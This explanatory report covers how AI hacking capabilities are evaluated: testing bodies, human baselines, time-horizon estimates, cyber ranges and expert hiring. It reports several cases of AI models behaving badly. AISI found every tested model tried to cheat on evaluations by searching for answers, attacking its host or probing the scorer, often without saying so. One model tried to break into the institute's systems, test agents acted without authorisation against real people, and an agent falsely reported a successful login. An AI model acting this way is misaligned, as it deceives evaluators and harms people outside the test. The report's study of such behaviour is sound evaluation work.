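On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump that could bring outside testing firms more work. They agreed that each company should have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check whether its safety controls work. The accord is voluntary, though Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called it morally binding. Companies can still limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. Because the accord concerns safety controls, an evaluator can also confirm that a company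 followed its procedures without knowing whether its hacking test was any good.

The government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton gets nearly all its revenue from the US government and employs many people with security clearances. A company like this can build tests inside a classified facility, which Irregular's ordinary staff presumably can't enter. It has little reason to please a laboratory but a strong reason to please the agency that renews its contract. Contractors may also sell AI systems to the same agencies, in which case a harsh result for one model could help a product they offer. The agency decides what they can publish, which will usually be very little.

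Research groups have the most freedom. In 2024, Stanford researchers published Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past contests that anyone can run on a model. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, doesn't take payment from laboratories for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. Grants and donations pay for most of this work. Researchers who rely on free or early access may still hesitate to annoy the company that provides it, and some donors have strong opinions about how dangerous AI is. But other people can repeat a public test and find its mistakes, so readers don't have to trust the researchers' motives.

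| Tester | Access to unreleased models | Government secrets | Freedom to publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, with CISA | Voluntary, from developers | Yes | Benchmark is classified | US taxpayers |
| CAISSI | Under agreements with developers | Some, through other agencies | Has stopped publishing model assessments | US taxpayers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, from developers | Some, through British agencies | Publishes some results | British taxpayers |
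| Laboratory teams | Own models, from early in training | Usually none | The company decides | The laboratory |
| Firms such as Irregular | When a client grants it | Usually none | The client usually has a say | Mostly laboratories |
| Contractors such as Booz Allen | When an agency grants it | Often | The agency decides | US agencies |
| Research groups | Sometimes | Usually none | Mostly free | Grants and donations |

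People with more operational knowledge therefore tend to have less freedom to publish. CAISSI and the British institute come closest to having both, so the order to stop publishing matters more than CAISSI's small budget might suggest.

### Senator Warner's account

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Banking Committee hearing about a test of Anthropic's AI model Mythos. He said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks, and named General Rudd as his source.

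Later that month, an unnamed US official gave a milder account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together on highly sensitive systems through Project Glasswing, a company programme that aims to secure important software. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

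Warner and the official may have been describing different stages of the same exercise. A model that found flaws in a few hours might have needed weeks to write working exploits and get through the network, or might have failed. It is also possible that Warner shortened a more careful briefing, or that the official was playing down an embarrassing result.

"Almost all" is just as hard to interpret. IBTimes UK took it to mean nearly every classified system in the test. If the agencies tested ten systems, that could mean nine of them, which is very different from nine-tenths of all the government's classified systems.

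Even a full list of the systems wouldn't show how well Mythos can hack. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so somebody presumably gave the model a starting point. That might have been an ordinary user's account, which a foreign spy would first have to steal, or a copy of the software's code, which a spy might never get. It also matters whether defenders were watching, how much help people gave the model, and how long a good human red team would have taken. If a human team with the same starting point also gets in within a day, the exercise is better evidence of weak networks than of the AI's skill.

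Warner probably couldn't have answered these questions in public even if he knew the answers. The two accounts agree that the exercise took place and that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in systems that are supposed to be very secure. That is worrying for the people who run those systems, but nobody without a clearance can use it to measure the model's ability.

That month, more than 100 security experts and company leaders signed the letter against the June directive, up from about 40 in early reports. They wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good" at it. Many of the signatories had an interest in saying so because they wanted their access back. But their claim was easier to assess than the earlier one, because a security team with access to several models can test them all on the same software and compare the results.

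### Should the tests be secret?

A good argument for the NSA's role is that a test of whether a model could stay hidden in a foreign ministry's network is better if the person who writes it has done something similar. Secrecy rules keep most people with that experience from helping civilian testers.

Secret tests also stay useful for longer, because developers can't train their models on the answers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI made this point about his company's chemistry benchmark in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), saying that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones. The problem is real, though Scale also has a commercial interest in raising it because it sells testing.

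When testing is secret, outsiders can't catch mistakes. Under the executive order, the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this makes the framework less credible because no outside expert checks the result. A test could make a model look harmless if its tasks were badly set up, or dangerous if they were too easy. The NSA is very good at hacking, but building a fair test of a model is a different skill.

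Secrecy also keeps evaluation results from people who could use them. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises the question of who gets to see them. Under the order, developers and researchers may learn the results "as appropriate". A hospital deciding how quickly to replace an old system has no such access, although it may be the target of an attack.

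Testers can keep a test's questions secret and still publish the results. Much of this dispute comes from assuming that a test must be wholly secret or wholly public. Scale kept its chemistry questions private but published the models' scores, with the top models answering about 67% correctly. Scale also reported that models mostly answered questions they had recognised as risky. In July, NIST started a programme that also tests models on data that developers can't see.

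The NSA could do much the same for hacking by keeping the tasks secret but publishing how many there were, how much time the model had, what access it started with, whether anyone was defending the network, and how often the model succeeded. Publishing even these details about an unreleased model might help a foreign government decide which laboratory to steal from. This risk is much smaller once a model is on sale, because foreign governments can then test it themselves.

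Anyone relying on a published score still has to trust whoever ran the test. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and relevant staff, and don't take money from the developers they would assess. The NSA and other agencies would make the final decision.

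This would address one conflict of interest but leave another. The centres Liu names work under contract to the Pentagon, their main customer, and would be checking the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. An outside assessment that took ten days would also use up a third of the longest access period the executive order allows. Still, a review of the NSA's method by a second group of experts would be better than none, and they could do much of that work before a new model arrives.

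Budd's request could do more for less money, since CAISSI already has agreements with developers and permission to test in classified environments. It could run an unclassified test of a model while the NSA runs a classified one. If the results differed widely, cleared staff from both agencies could find out why and tell the intelligence committees of Congress, and CAISSI could publish its own results. But the White House would have to let it publish again. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force may influence that decision, since it has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and oversees the NSA.

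## What human experts contribute to a test of AI hacking

A test of AI hacking goes through roughly the same steps whichever organisation runs it. The testers choose a threat, build tasks that represent it and time people on those tasks. Then they run the model, check its results and decide what the results mean outside the test. Computers already do a lot of this work.

| Step | What a program can do | What takes an expert |
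|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | Very little | Deciding which attackers and targets matter |
| Building tasks | Run the practice network and reset it after each attempt | Designing realistic defences and spotting unintended shortcuts |
| Timing people | Run the clock and record the screen | Doing the task |
| Helping the model | Repeat the test with more computing power | Working out why the model got stuck |
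| Checking results | Compare answers and pick out suspicious runs | Confirming that a flaw is real and the model didn't cheat |
| Judging real attacks | Combine people's estimates | Making the estimates |

### Choosing a threat and building tasks

Testers have to decide which attackers they are worried about, because a model might help some a great deal and others hardly at all. A teenager who wants to deface a website, for example, needs different skills from an agency that wants to stay inside a ministry's network for a year. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the non-profit SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) drafted a list of attack types and revised it several times with four cybersecurity experts before settling on nine. A program could not have checked the list, because it depends on what real attackers want and are likely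 to try.

Testers used to take most of their tasks from public capture-the-flag contests. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) explained that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included anything like a defender watching the network. AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising or testing attacks), with several operating systems and some defensive software.

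Experts also have to judge how hard each task is. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the easiest tasks suit an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and the hardest usually require more than ten years. Private testers rely on experts too. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes tasks that specialists write and the firm keeps confidential.

Mistakes in a task can be hard to see from the score, because a model that fails an impossible task appears to lack skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that nobody could have solved because the institute had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. Timing experts on a task before the model attempts it also tests the task, because they will often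 find this kind of mistake.

### Turning human times into a time horizon

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the tasks given to a model. It makes scores easier to interpret, since "solved 60% of tasks" means little to someone who doesn't know whether the tasks take a professional ten minutes or ten hours.

The non-profit METR turns human times into a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to hacking. It fits this logistic curve:

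P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the model's chance of solving a task, t is the time a human expert needs for that task, and h is the model's time horizon. β controls how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The testers know t for each task and whether the model solved it, and a program finds the values of h and β that best fit the results.

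Suppose a model has a horizon of three hours and β is 0.7. Its chance of success is 80% on a 45-minute task, 50% on a three-hour task and 20% on a 12-hour task. So a three-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can do every task that takes a person three hours. Testers who want more dependable results often report the 80% horizon, which for this model is 45 minutes.

Sean Peters later founded Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which published a larger study in 2026 with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours. It also reports that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024.

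If the hired experts all took twice as long as a typical professional, every t in the formula would double and so would h, although the model would be no better at hacking. An error of that size equals 5.7 months of progress at the recent rate. It wouldn't change the doubling time if the times for short and long tasks were off by the same factor, so the trend in h is more reliable than its level. But errors are probably larger for long tasks, which fewer people have time to attempt.

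Peters's own work gives some idea of how much the method can affect horizon estimates. In mid-2025 he estimated a horizon of only six minutes for the best models. An increase from six minutes to three hours is 30-fold in well under a year, but at one doubling every 5.7 months the models should have improved only about threefold. Most of the remaining tenfold difference probably comes from changes in the method. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) noted that the earlier study had given each model a single attempt. He also conceded that the human times he used as his anchor could be a significant reason his horizons were so low.

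According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had timed people on just over a third of the tasks in its main set and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and AISI had few human times for those. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon (the length of tasks AI can complete, measured in human working time) was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months.

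### Ten professionals on one network

The best evidence of how much professionals differ comes from a Stanford study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025). Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines and was in use during the test. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work.

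The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. It is a scaffold, which is software that surrounds an AI model and gives it tools, notes and a way to divide up work. A supervising model assigns jobs to copies of a model working in parallel, and another part of the system checks their findings. They ran one version that used several companies' models and a cheaper version that used only GPT-5.

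Participants earned points for each flaw based on how hard it was to find and exploit, plus one to eight points for how serious it was. Those who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a few points for exploitation instead of gaining them. The better version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 and came second overall. The ten people scored between 25.4 and 111.4.

The best professional scored more than four times as much as the worst, although all ten had enough experience for the researchers to select them. A tester who hires only one or two people could get a baseline almost anywhere in that range. The table lists every possible baseline of one or two people, calculated from the Stanford scores.

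| Human baseline | Possible score | Better ARTEMIS (95.2) wins | Cheaper ARTEMIS (53.2) wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 25.4 to 111.4 | Against 9 of 10 people | Against 5 of 10 people |
| Average of two people | 25.9 to 100.7 | Against 43 of 45 pairs | Against 15 of 45 pairs |
| Average of all ten | 61.2 | Yes | No |

With one person as the baseline, the cheaper version has about a 50% chance of "beating a human professional", depending on who is chosen. An average of three people would typically still be off by about 16 points, which is more than a quarter of the true average. A tester would need about 22 people to reduce the typical error to 10%.

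A small human baseline is less misleading when the model is far better or far worse than nearly all experts. For example, the better version of ARTEMIS would have looked good against almost any two of the human experts.

Times vary as much as scores do. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of how beginners learn hacking puzzles, people took an average of 7.7 hours on one puzzle, with a standard deviation of 9.1 hours. Testers also have to decide what to do about people who give up. If they count only those who finished, the task looks shorter than it is.

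The Stanford ranking also depends on what the researchers chose to reward. The professional who came first overall earned much of their score from technical difficulty, and would have come fourth on seriousness alone. A client who cared only about damage might therefore have preferred another participant's report. ARTEMIS came second overall and would also have come second on seriousness alone.

The comparison has other limits, most of which Lin and colleagues acknowledge. A normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about this test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The top scorer had also studied the network from outside before the official start. OpenAI supported the work with an unrestricted gift. The models are now more than a year old, so the ranking no longer shows how AI compares with people, but the differences between the ten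 professionals are still informative.

### What it costs to time people

If three experts each attempt 50 tasks that take eight hours apiece, the test requires 50 × 3 × 8 = 1,200 expert hours. Lin and colleagues put the price of a professional penetration tester at $60 an hour, and their participants earned up to $200 an hour if they worked the minimum of ten hours.

| Length of each task | Expert hours | Cost at $60 an hour | Cost at $200 an hour |
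|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,200 | $72,000 | $240,000 |
| 40 hours | 6,000 | $360,000 | $1,200,000 |

If horizons keep doubling every 5.7 months, a three-hour horizon will reach 40 hours in about 21 months. Testers will then need tasks of about that length, because a test is most informative when the model fails some of it.

An AI laboratory could easily afford $1.2 million, but that is 12% of the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. These sums pay only for the timing. The tester also has to pay people to design and check the tasks, and to repeat any that turn out to be broken. If people give up on a third of attempts, getting three finished attempts per task takes 50% more attempts.

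Experts' time may be harder to find than the money to pay them. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered volunteer work or up to $100 an hour. The minimum was 6 to 12 hours, with 30 or more for people whose skills matched well. If everyone gave 30 hours, the eight-hour tasks would need 40 people and the 40-hour tasks would need 200. Few people with a full-time job can take a week off to solve one 40-hour task.

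Ten people giving 30 hours each would supply 300 hours for Lyptus's own baseline, or about one hour per task. Many of the tasks were much shorter than that, but the study is unlikely to have timed several people on each of the long ones.

Contests are a cheaper source of human results than hiring experts, because the players would compete anyway. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have placed 22nd out of 161 teams in one contest of AI against people if it had started on time. A field that size is a much larger sample than any testing body could hire. But contestants choose puzzles they expect to enjoy, and they often work in teams. Testers who use the fastest team's time are also comparing the model with exceptional people.

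### Helping the model show its full ability

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its hacking ability. It may refuse on safety grounds, lack a tool it needs or run out of computing power. Testers try to remove these obstacles, a process they call elicitation.

In the Stanford study, GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, 38.6 with OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 with a research scaffold called CyAgent. The CyAgent score was lower than those of all ten people. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refused the task and found nothing, but the same Claude model did not refuse inside ARTEMIS. A tester who tried only the standard tools would have seriously underestimated both models.

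Experts can also find out which part of a job a model can't do. The Stanford researchers gave ARTEMIS hints of varying strength about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With the hints, it found all four at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting one. They could learn this only because people had already found the flaws and someone understood them well enough to write the hints.

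Raising the computing budget takes no hacking skill, and it can change the result just as much. The budget is counted in tokens, which are small pieces of text, and it limits how much a model can read and write during a task. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At the recent rate of progress, newer models would take ten months to bring the same gain. A program can find the budget at which a model stops improving, but deciding how much a criminal gang or a foreign ministry would spend takes some knowledge of those organizations.

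Someone has to monitor the AI agents during a test. In the Stanford study, a member of the research team followed every agent's run and could stop it by killing the program, shutting down the machine or cutting its connection. These monitors were computer science students with security experience, so the job doesn't always require an expert, but it does require someone who can tell a normal attack from one that is about to leave the permitted area. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

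### Checking what the model did

A computer can mark a capture-the-flag task by checking for a hidden string, but real networks contain no such strings, so people have to check the results. In the Stanford study, the researchers and the university's IT staff checked each reported flaw. They found that 14 of the 41 submitted by AI agents were wrong, compared with 2 of the 71 submitted by professionals. One agent, ARTEMIS, reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had replied "OK". The website had rejected the password and sent the agent back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

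A model can submit the correct string without doing what the testers wanted to measure. AISI looked for cheating in its own tests, meaning actions that the rules forbade or that fell outside the task. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the machine they were running on and probed the scoring software for the answer. Every model AISI checked had tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

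AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of these cheating attempts succeeded in the results it published. It reviews transcripts by hand to make sure. When asked, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so neither asking them nor reading that reasoning is enough.

AISI also saves expert time by using another AI model to monitor runs for cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If a person needs half an hour to read a run and is paid $200 an hour, reading all 475 takes about 238 hours and costs $47,500, while reading only the 67 takes about 34 hours and costs $6,700. But AISI warns that the monitor may miss some cheating, so people still have to read a sample of the runs it passed. People also supplied the known examples of cheating that AISI used to check the monitor.

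### From a test score to a real attack

Many people care more about what a model helps an unskilled person do than about what it can do alone. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure that help in a randomised trial. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recruited 157 people, gave half of them access to AI models and had everyone attempt three simulated attacks. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

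AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest attack, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without it, and the gap was 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, including the estimate that novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI.

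A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that AI had no effect. If about half the participants were novices, roughly 40 novices had AI and 40 didn't. Chance alone could then produce a gap of around 20 points, so the trial was too small to confirm an 18-point effect even if it was real. The models also refused at some point to answer half of the participants who had access to them, and a determined criminal would try harder to get around those refusals.

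RAND published the trial in May 2026 and a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, four weeks later. In the follow-up, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running newer models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operator needed no knowledge of hacking and mainly had to restart programs that had stopped responding.

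The two results are compatible because the researchers changed both the models and the way people used them. In the trial, people did the work themselves with advice from a chatbot, while in the follow-up the agent did it. Anyone who relied on the trial alone in May would have badly underestimated what a novice could do by then. The follow-up had no control group, and one model used progress that another had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly repaired after an attack. It is also a reason to reset a practice network completely between runs, so that the second model doesn't get credit for the first one's work.

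SaferAI tried to estimate financial damage from AI test scores. For each kind of attack, Murray and colleagues multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. For example, if 100 groups make ten attempts each, 5% of attempts succeed and each success does $200,000 of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. The researchers then asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two public hacking benchmarks.

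Nine experts made these estimates for one of the nine kinds of attack. They used the Delphi method, in which people first estimate separately, then discuss their disagreements and estimate again. They agreed reasonably well about probabilities, but much less about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage. These disagreements multiply, so in the example, an expert who expects AI to triple both the number of groups and the attempts each one makes would predict $90 million of damage, compared with $10 million for an expert who expects no change. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, which is where a forecast would be most useful.

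Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The exercise is more useful for finding out what experts disagree about, and in this case more data on how attackers behave might help more than another hacking test. The field is also small. Jair Aguirre, the lead author of RAND's trial, and a researcher from Irregular both co-wrote the paper with Murray, so the studies are less independent than they look.

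### A test that lasted one attempt

AISI's tests in 2026 show how quickly this work can go out of date. Its cyber range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a small company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. By then the institute's shorter tasks were also becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, so AISI could not tell how far beyond 12 hours the model's time horizon extended.

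The institute built a much harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with encrypted internal traffic, automated protection on its machines and a separate workstation for administrators. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Nobody deliberately built a route through it. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relays another outlet's summary, the NCSC's reviewers didn't find a complete route.

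Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI announced on 1 December that two such models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The range "was solved the first time we used it", the institute said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

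GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. If one specialist had built the range in five months of full-time work at $200 an hour, it would have cost about $173,000, as much as a thousand of those runs. The 2.5 million token limit that AISI uses to calculate time horizons would have stopped the median run about 3% of the way through.

AISI misconfigured a router, which made the range easier than intended. The models could reach protected internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. AISI's review missed the error. It makes it harder to say what the models could do from outside a company, but it doesn't explain why they did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that failed every time. AISI plans to fix the router and test the models from both starting positions.

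The range was also easier because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and no security team was watching. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying the results don't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or avoid a capable security team. Haigh also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies without human help. He couldn't have reached that second judgement from the range alone, because it depends on knowing how badly many real companies protect themselves.

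Experts can also disagree about what counts as a well-defended target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI later found that the same model could take over a network that AISI described as hardened. The two organizations may have meant different things by "hardened", and AISI's router error may explain some of the difference. The word's meaning matters because OpenAI puts a model in its highest risk category, Critical, if it can build working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a simple instruction. Someone has to decide what "many" and "hardened" mean before a program can apply that definition.

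### Could programs replace the experts?

There is a serious case that testers could do most of the work without human experts. No expert is needed to check whether a model has found a hidden string, and AI models can read thousands of transcripts, more than any human team would get through. Testers can also keep a benchmark fresh without inventing every task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, the score was 39%, according to a blog post by the software company noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*. New flaws appear every week, so testers could keep updating benchmarks this way for a long time.

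Human times may also become less useful as models improve. Once a model solves every task estimated to take an expert 12 hours, it matters little if one of those tasks really takes nine. Testers can still compare models without a human baseline, by looking at how many tasks each solves or how much each costs to run. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra did better on Zero Energy than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testers will probably cut back first on timing how long people take to complete tasks, because it is expensive, gets more expensive as tasks get longer, and mainly produces a number that a change in token budget can triple. It would still be worth paying for in a few cases, such as the Mythos exercise on classified systems, which is hard to interpret without knowing how long a human team would take.

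AI graders are harder to trust with the other jobs. A grader that misses a clever form of cheating will miss it every time, so its results will look consistent. The only way to detect the error is to compare the grader with people on the same cases. SaferAI made this kind of comparison for risk estimates, asking AI models to play the part of experts. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but the models predicted less total risk, with more certainty, and the gap grew as the tasks got harder. Nobody knows yet whether the people or the models were right, but a tester who had used only the models would not have known that they disagreed.

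Experts are likely to be most useful where current tests are weakest. Both AISI and RAND want tests with active defenders. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% at evasion, one point more than the previous model. Evasion is also the subject former government operators know best, though it is the one they are least able to discuss.

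Using human defenders in the test would be expensive. Two defenders watching 12 runs of 15.4 hours would work about 370 hours in total, which would cost between $22,000 and $74,000 at the rates above. Running the model for all 12 runs cost about $2,000. AISI could use AI defenders instead and run the test as often as it liked, but it would first have to hire a good human team to show that the AI defenders notice roughly what the team does.

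## Who can be hired to judge AI hacking

Testers need other experts besides human defenders. Most people who could help are former agency operators, exploit developers, penetration testers, players in hacking competitions or academics. No single group can do every part of a test well, and the people who know most about real intrusions are often the hardest to hire.

### Five groups of experts

A † marks an entry as a judgement, and a † on a column heading applies to every entry in that column.

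| Group | Best use in a test † | Cost | Security clearance | Main conflict of interest † |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former agency operators | Designing defences, judging whether an attack would go unnoticed | Up to $197,200 a year in most US government posts, at least $320,000 at Anthropic | Held one, but may need it renewed † | Loyalty to their old agency, or hopes of working for it again |
| Exploit developers | Planting flaws, checking that exploits are reliable | About $178,000 a year to match the freelance income estimated earlier † | Needed for classified contracts | Could profit from flaws that a model finds |
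| Penetration testers | Building company networks, setting human baselines, checking reports | $60 to $200 an hour | Usually none † | May sell AI testing, or lose work to AI |
| Competition players | Writing puzzles and finding shortcuts in them | Very little if they would compete anyway | Not needed to compete † | May prefer puzzles that suit them |
| Academics | Designing fair comparisons, analysing results | £45,505 to £51,241 a year in one British post | Usually none † | May rely on laboratories for grants or access |

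A former operator might notice that no administrator ever logs in to a practice network, so an intruder has nobody to hide from. Few other people would catch that. But an operator who left government ten years ago may never have faced the security software that companies use now, and secrecy rules limit what any former operator can explain.

Exploit developers can judge whether an exploit that worked once would work on a thousand different phones. But they have a conflict of interest, because a model may find a flaw worth far more than their fee. Fifty hours of checking at $200 an hour pays $10,000, while even a seller who doesn't know the market might get $100,000 for a good exploit. The tester hiring them should therefore settle who owns any new flaws, and who reports them, before the work starts.

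Penetration testers are easier to find and are used to explaining weaknesses to people who can't hack. But they may have a stake in judging AI to be weak. Nearly all the British firms in DSIT's study doubted that AI could run a red-team operation, but newer models could soon do so. Some firms may have been defending their trade, though it is at least as likely that they had only tried weak systems.

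People who play in hacking competitions look for shortcuts for fun, so they are good at finding an unintended route to a puzzle's hidden string before a model does. They get less practice at avoiding detection, because most puzzles have no defender who might notice them.

Academics know how to choose a sample and tell a real difference from chance. In the Stanford study, researchers designed the comparison, professionals did the hacking and computer science students watched the AI agents. A tester could divide the work the same way and would not need anyone who is good at all three.

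### How many former agency staff could help?

The estimate of more than 10,000 non-retired alumni of the NSA, CISA and Cyber Command comes from an opinion piece that The Cipher Brief published in or before May 2024. The piece gives the number "by our estimate" without explaining the method. One of its authors spent almost a decade in US intelligence, according to The Cipher Brief's *Evan Rosenfield*, so the guess may be well informed, but readers can't check it.

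A rough calculation suggests that 10,000 non-retired alumni is about right. If an agency of 26,000 loses 5% of its staff a year, and half of them leave before retirement, it gains 650 such alumni a year and reaches 10,000 in about 15 years. The NSA may be larger. Defense One (2025) cites a Maryland fact sheet that puts its workforce at 39,000, which would shorten the time to about ten years. The total has probably grown since 2024, because the NSA and CISA together lost around 3,000 people in 2025, although many of those who left the NSA were old enough to retire.

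Few of these alumni were advanced operators, because most jobs at the three agencies don't involve breaking into anything. The article's examples include a mathematician who now works on quantum-safe cryptography, an intelligence analyst at a technology company, and people in product management and customer-facing jobs. The article argues that the agencies should invite alumni to briefings and have them recommend government work to applicants, which didn't require a count of hackers.

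Staff turnover at the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, gives another estimate of the number of former operators. If the unit had 2,000 people and lost 8.5% of them a year, about 1,700 left over ten years. Many were developers, analysts or managers. If one in four was an operator, 425 operators left, which is close to the estimate of 500 that assumes one in 20 alumni was an operator. Both estimates depend on a guess about the share of operators, so their agreement is weak evidence.

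If half of the 425 left in the last five years, and one in ten of those is free and willing to help, about 20 are available. That is far too few to time on a large set of week-long tasks, but enough to design the defences for several tests and review the results. A testing organisation might need only three or four of them, but it would have to find out who they are.

### Advertised jobs and pay

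Britain's AI Security Institute has fairly open hiring requirements. In *Cybersecurity Engineer*, a job advertisement from March 2026, it asked for good Python skills and experience in at least one of several fields, including penetration testing, hacking contests and bug bounties. Its examples of suitable candidates included a penetration tester with one year's experience. The engineer would spend 60% of the time designing and building tests, including adding simulated users and defensive monitoring to practice networks.

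Late in 2026 the AI Security Institute was also collecting names for future vacancies. Its *Expression of Interest* encourages people of any nationality to apply. Recruits need a criminal record check and basic vetting before they start, and some posts require more. Nearly half of the top salary is a technical allowance, on which the institute makes no pension contribution.

The US centre asked for much more. The job in NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* advertisement, which closed on 17 February, was to connect the centre's AI tests with real attacks. According to the full advertisement, applicants needed at least a year of advanced offensive work, such as exploit development, and a current top secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. They also needed a degree in computer science, or another degree with enough mathematics, statistics and computing.

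Those rules excluded a contest champion without a degree, and many former Navy and Marine Corps operators, because those services train only enlisted personnel as operators and many of them don't have degrees. They also excluded anyone whose clearance had lapsed. Most people who qualified already worked for the government or its contractors, so the centre would usually have hired an expert away from another agency. The job required an active clearance because it involved classified intelligence from the first day.

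Offensive experience earned almost no extra pay. NIST (2025) had advertised a more general evaluation job at the centre two months earlier for $120,579 to $195,200. By 30 September 2026 the centre's cyber team was not hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, although ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the centre had lost staff.

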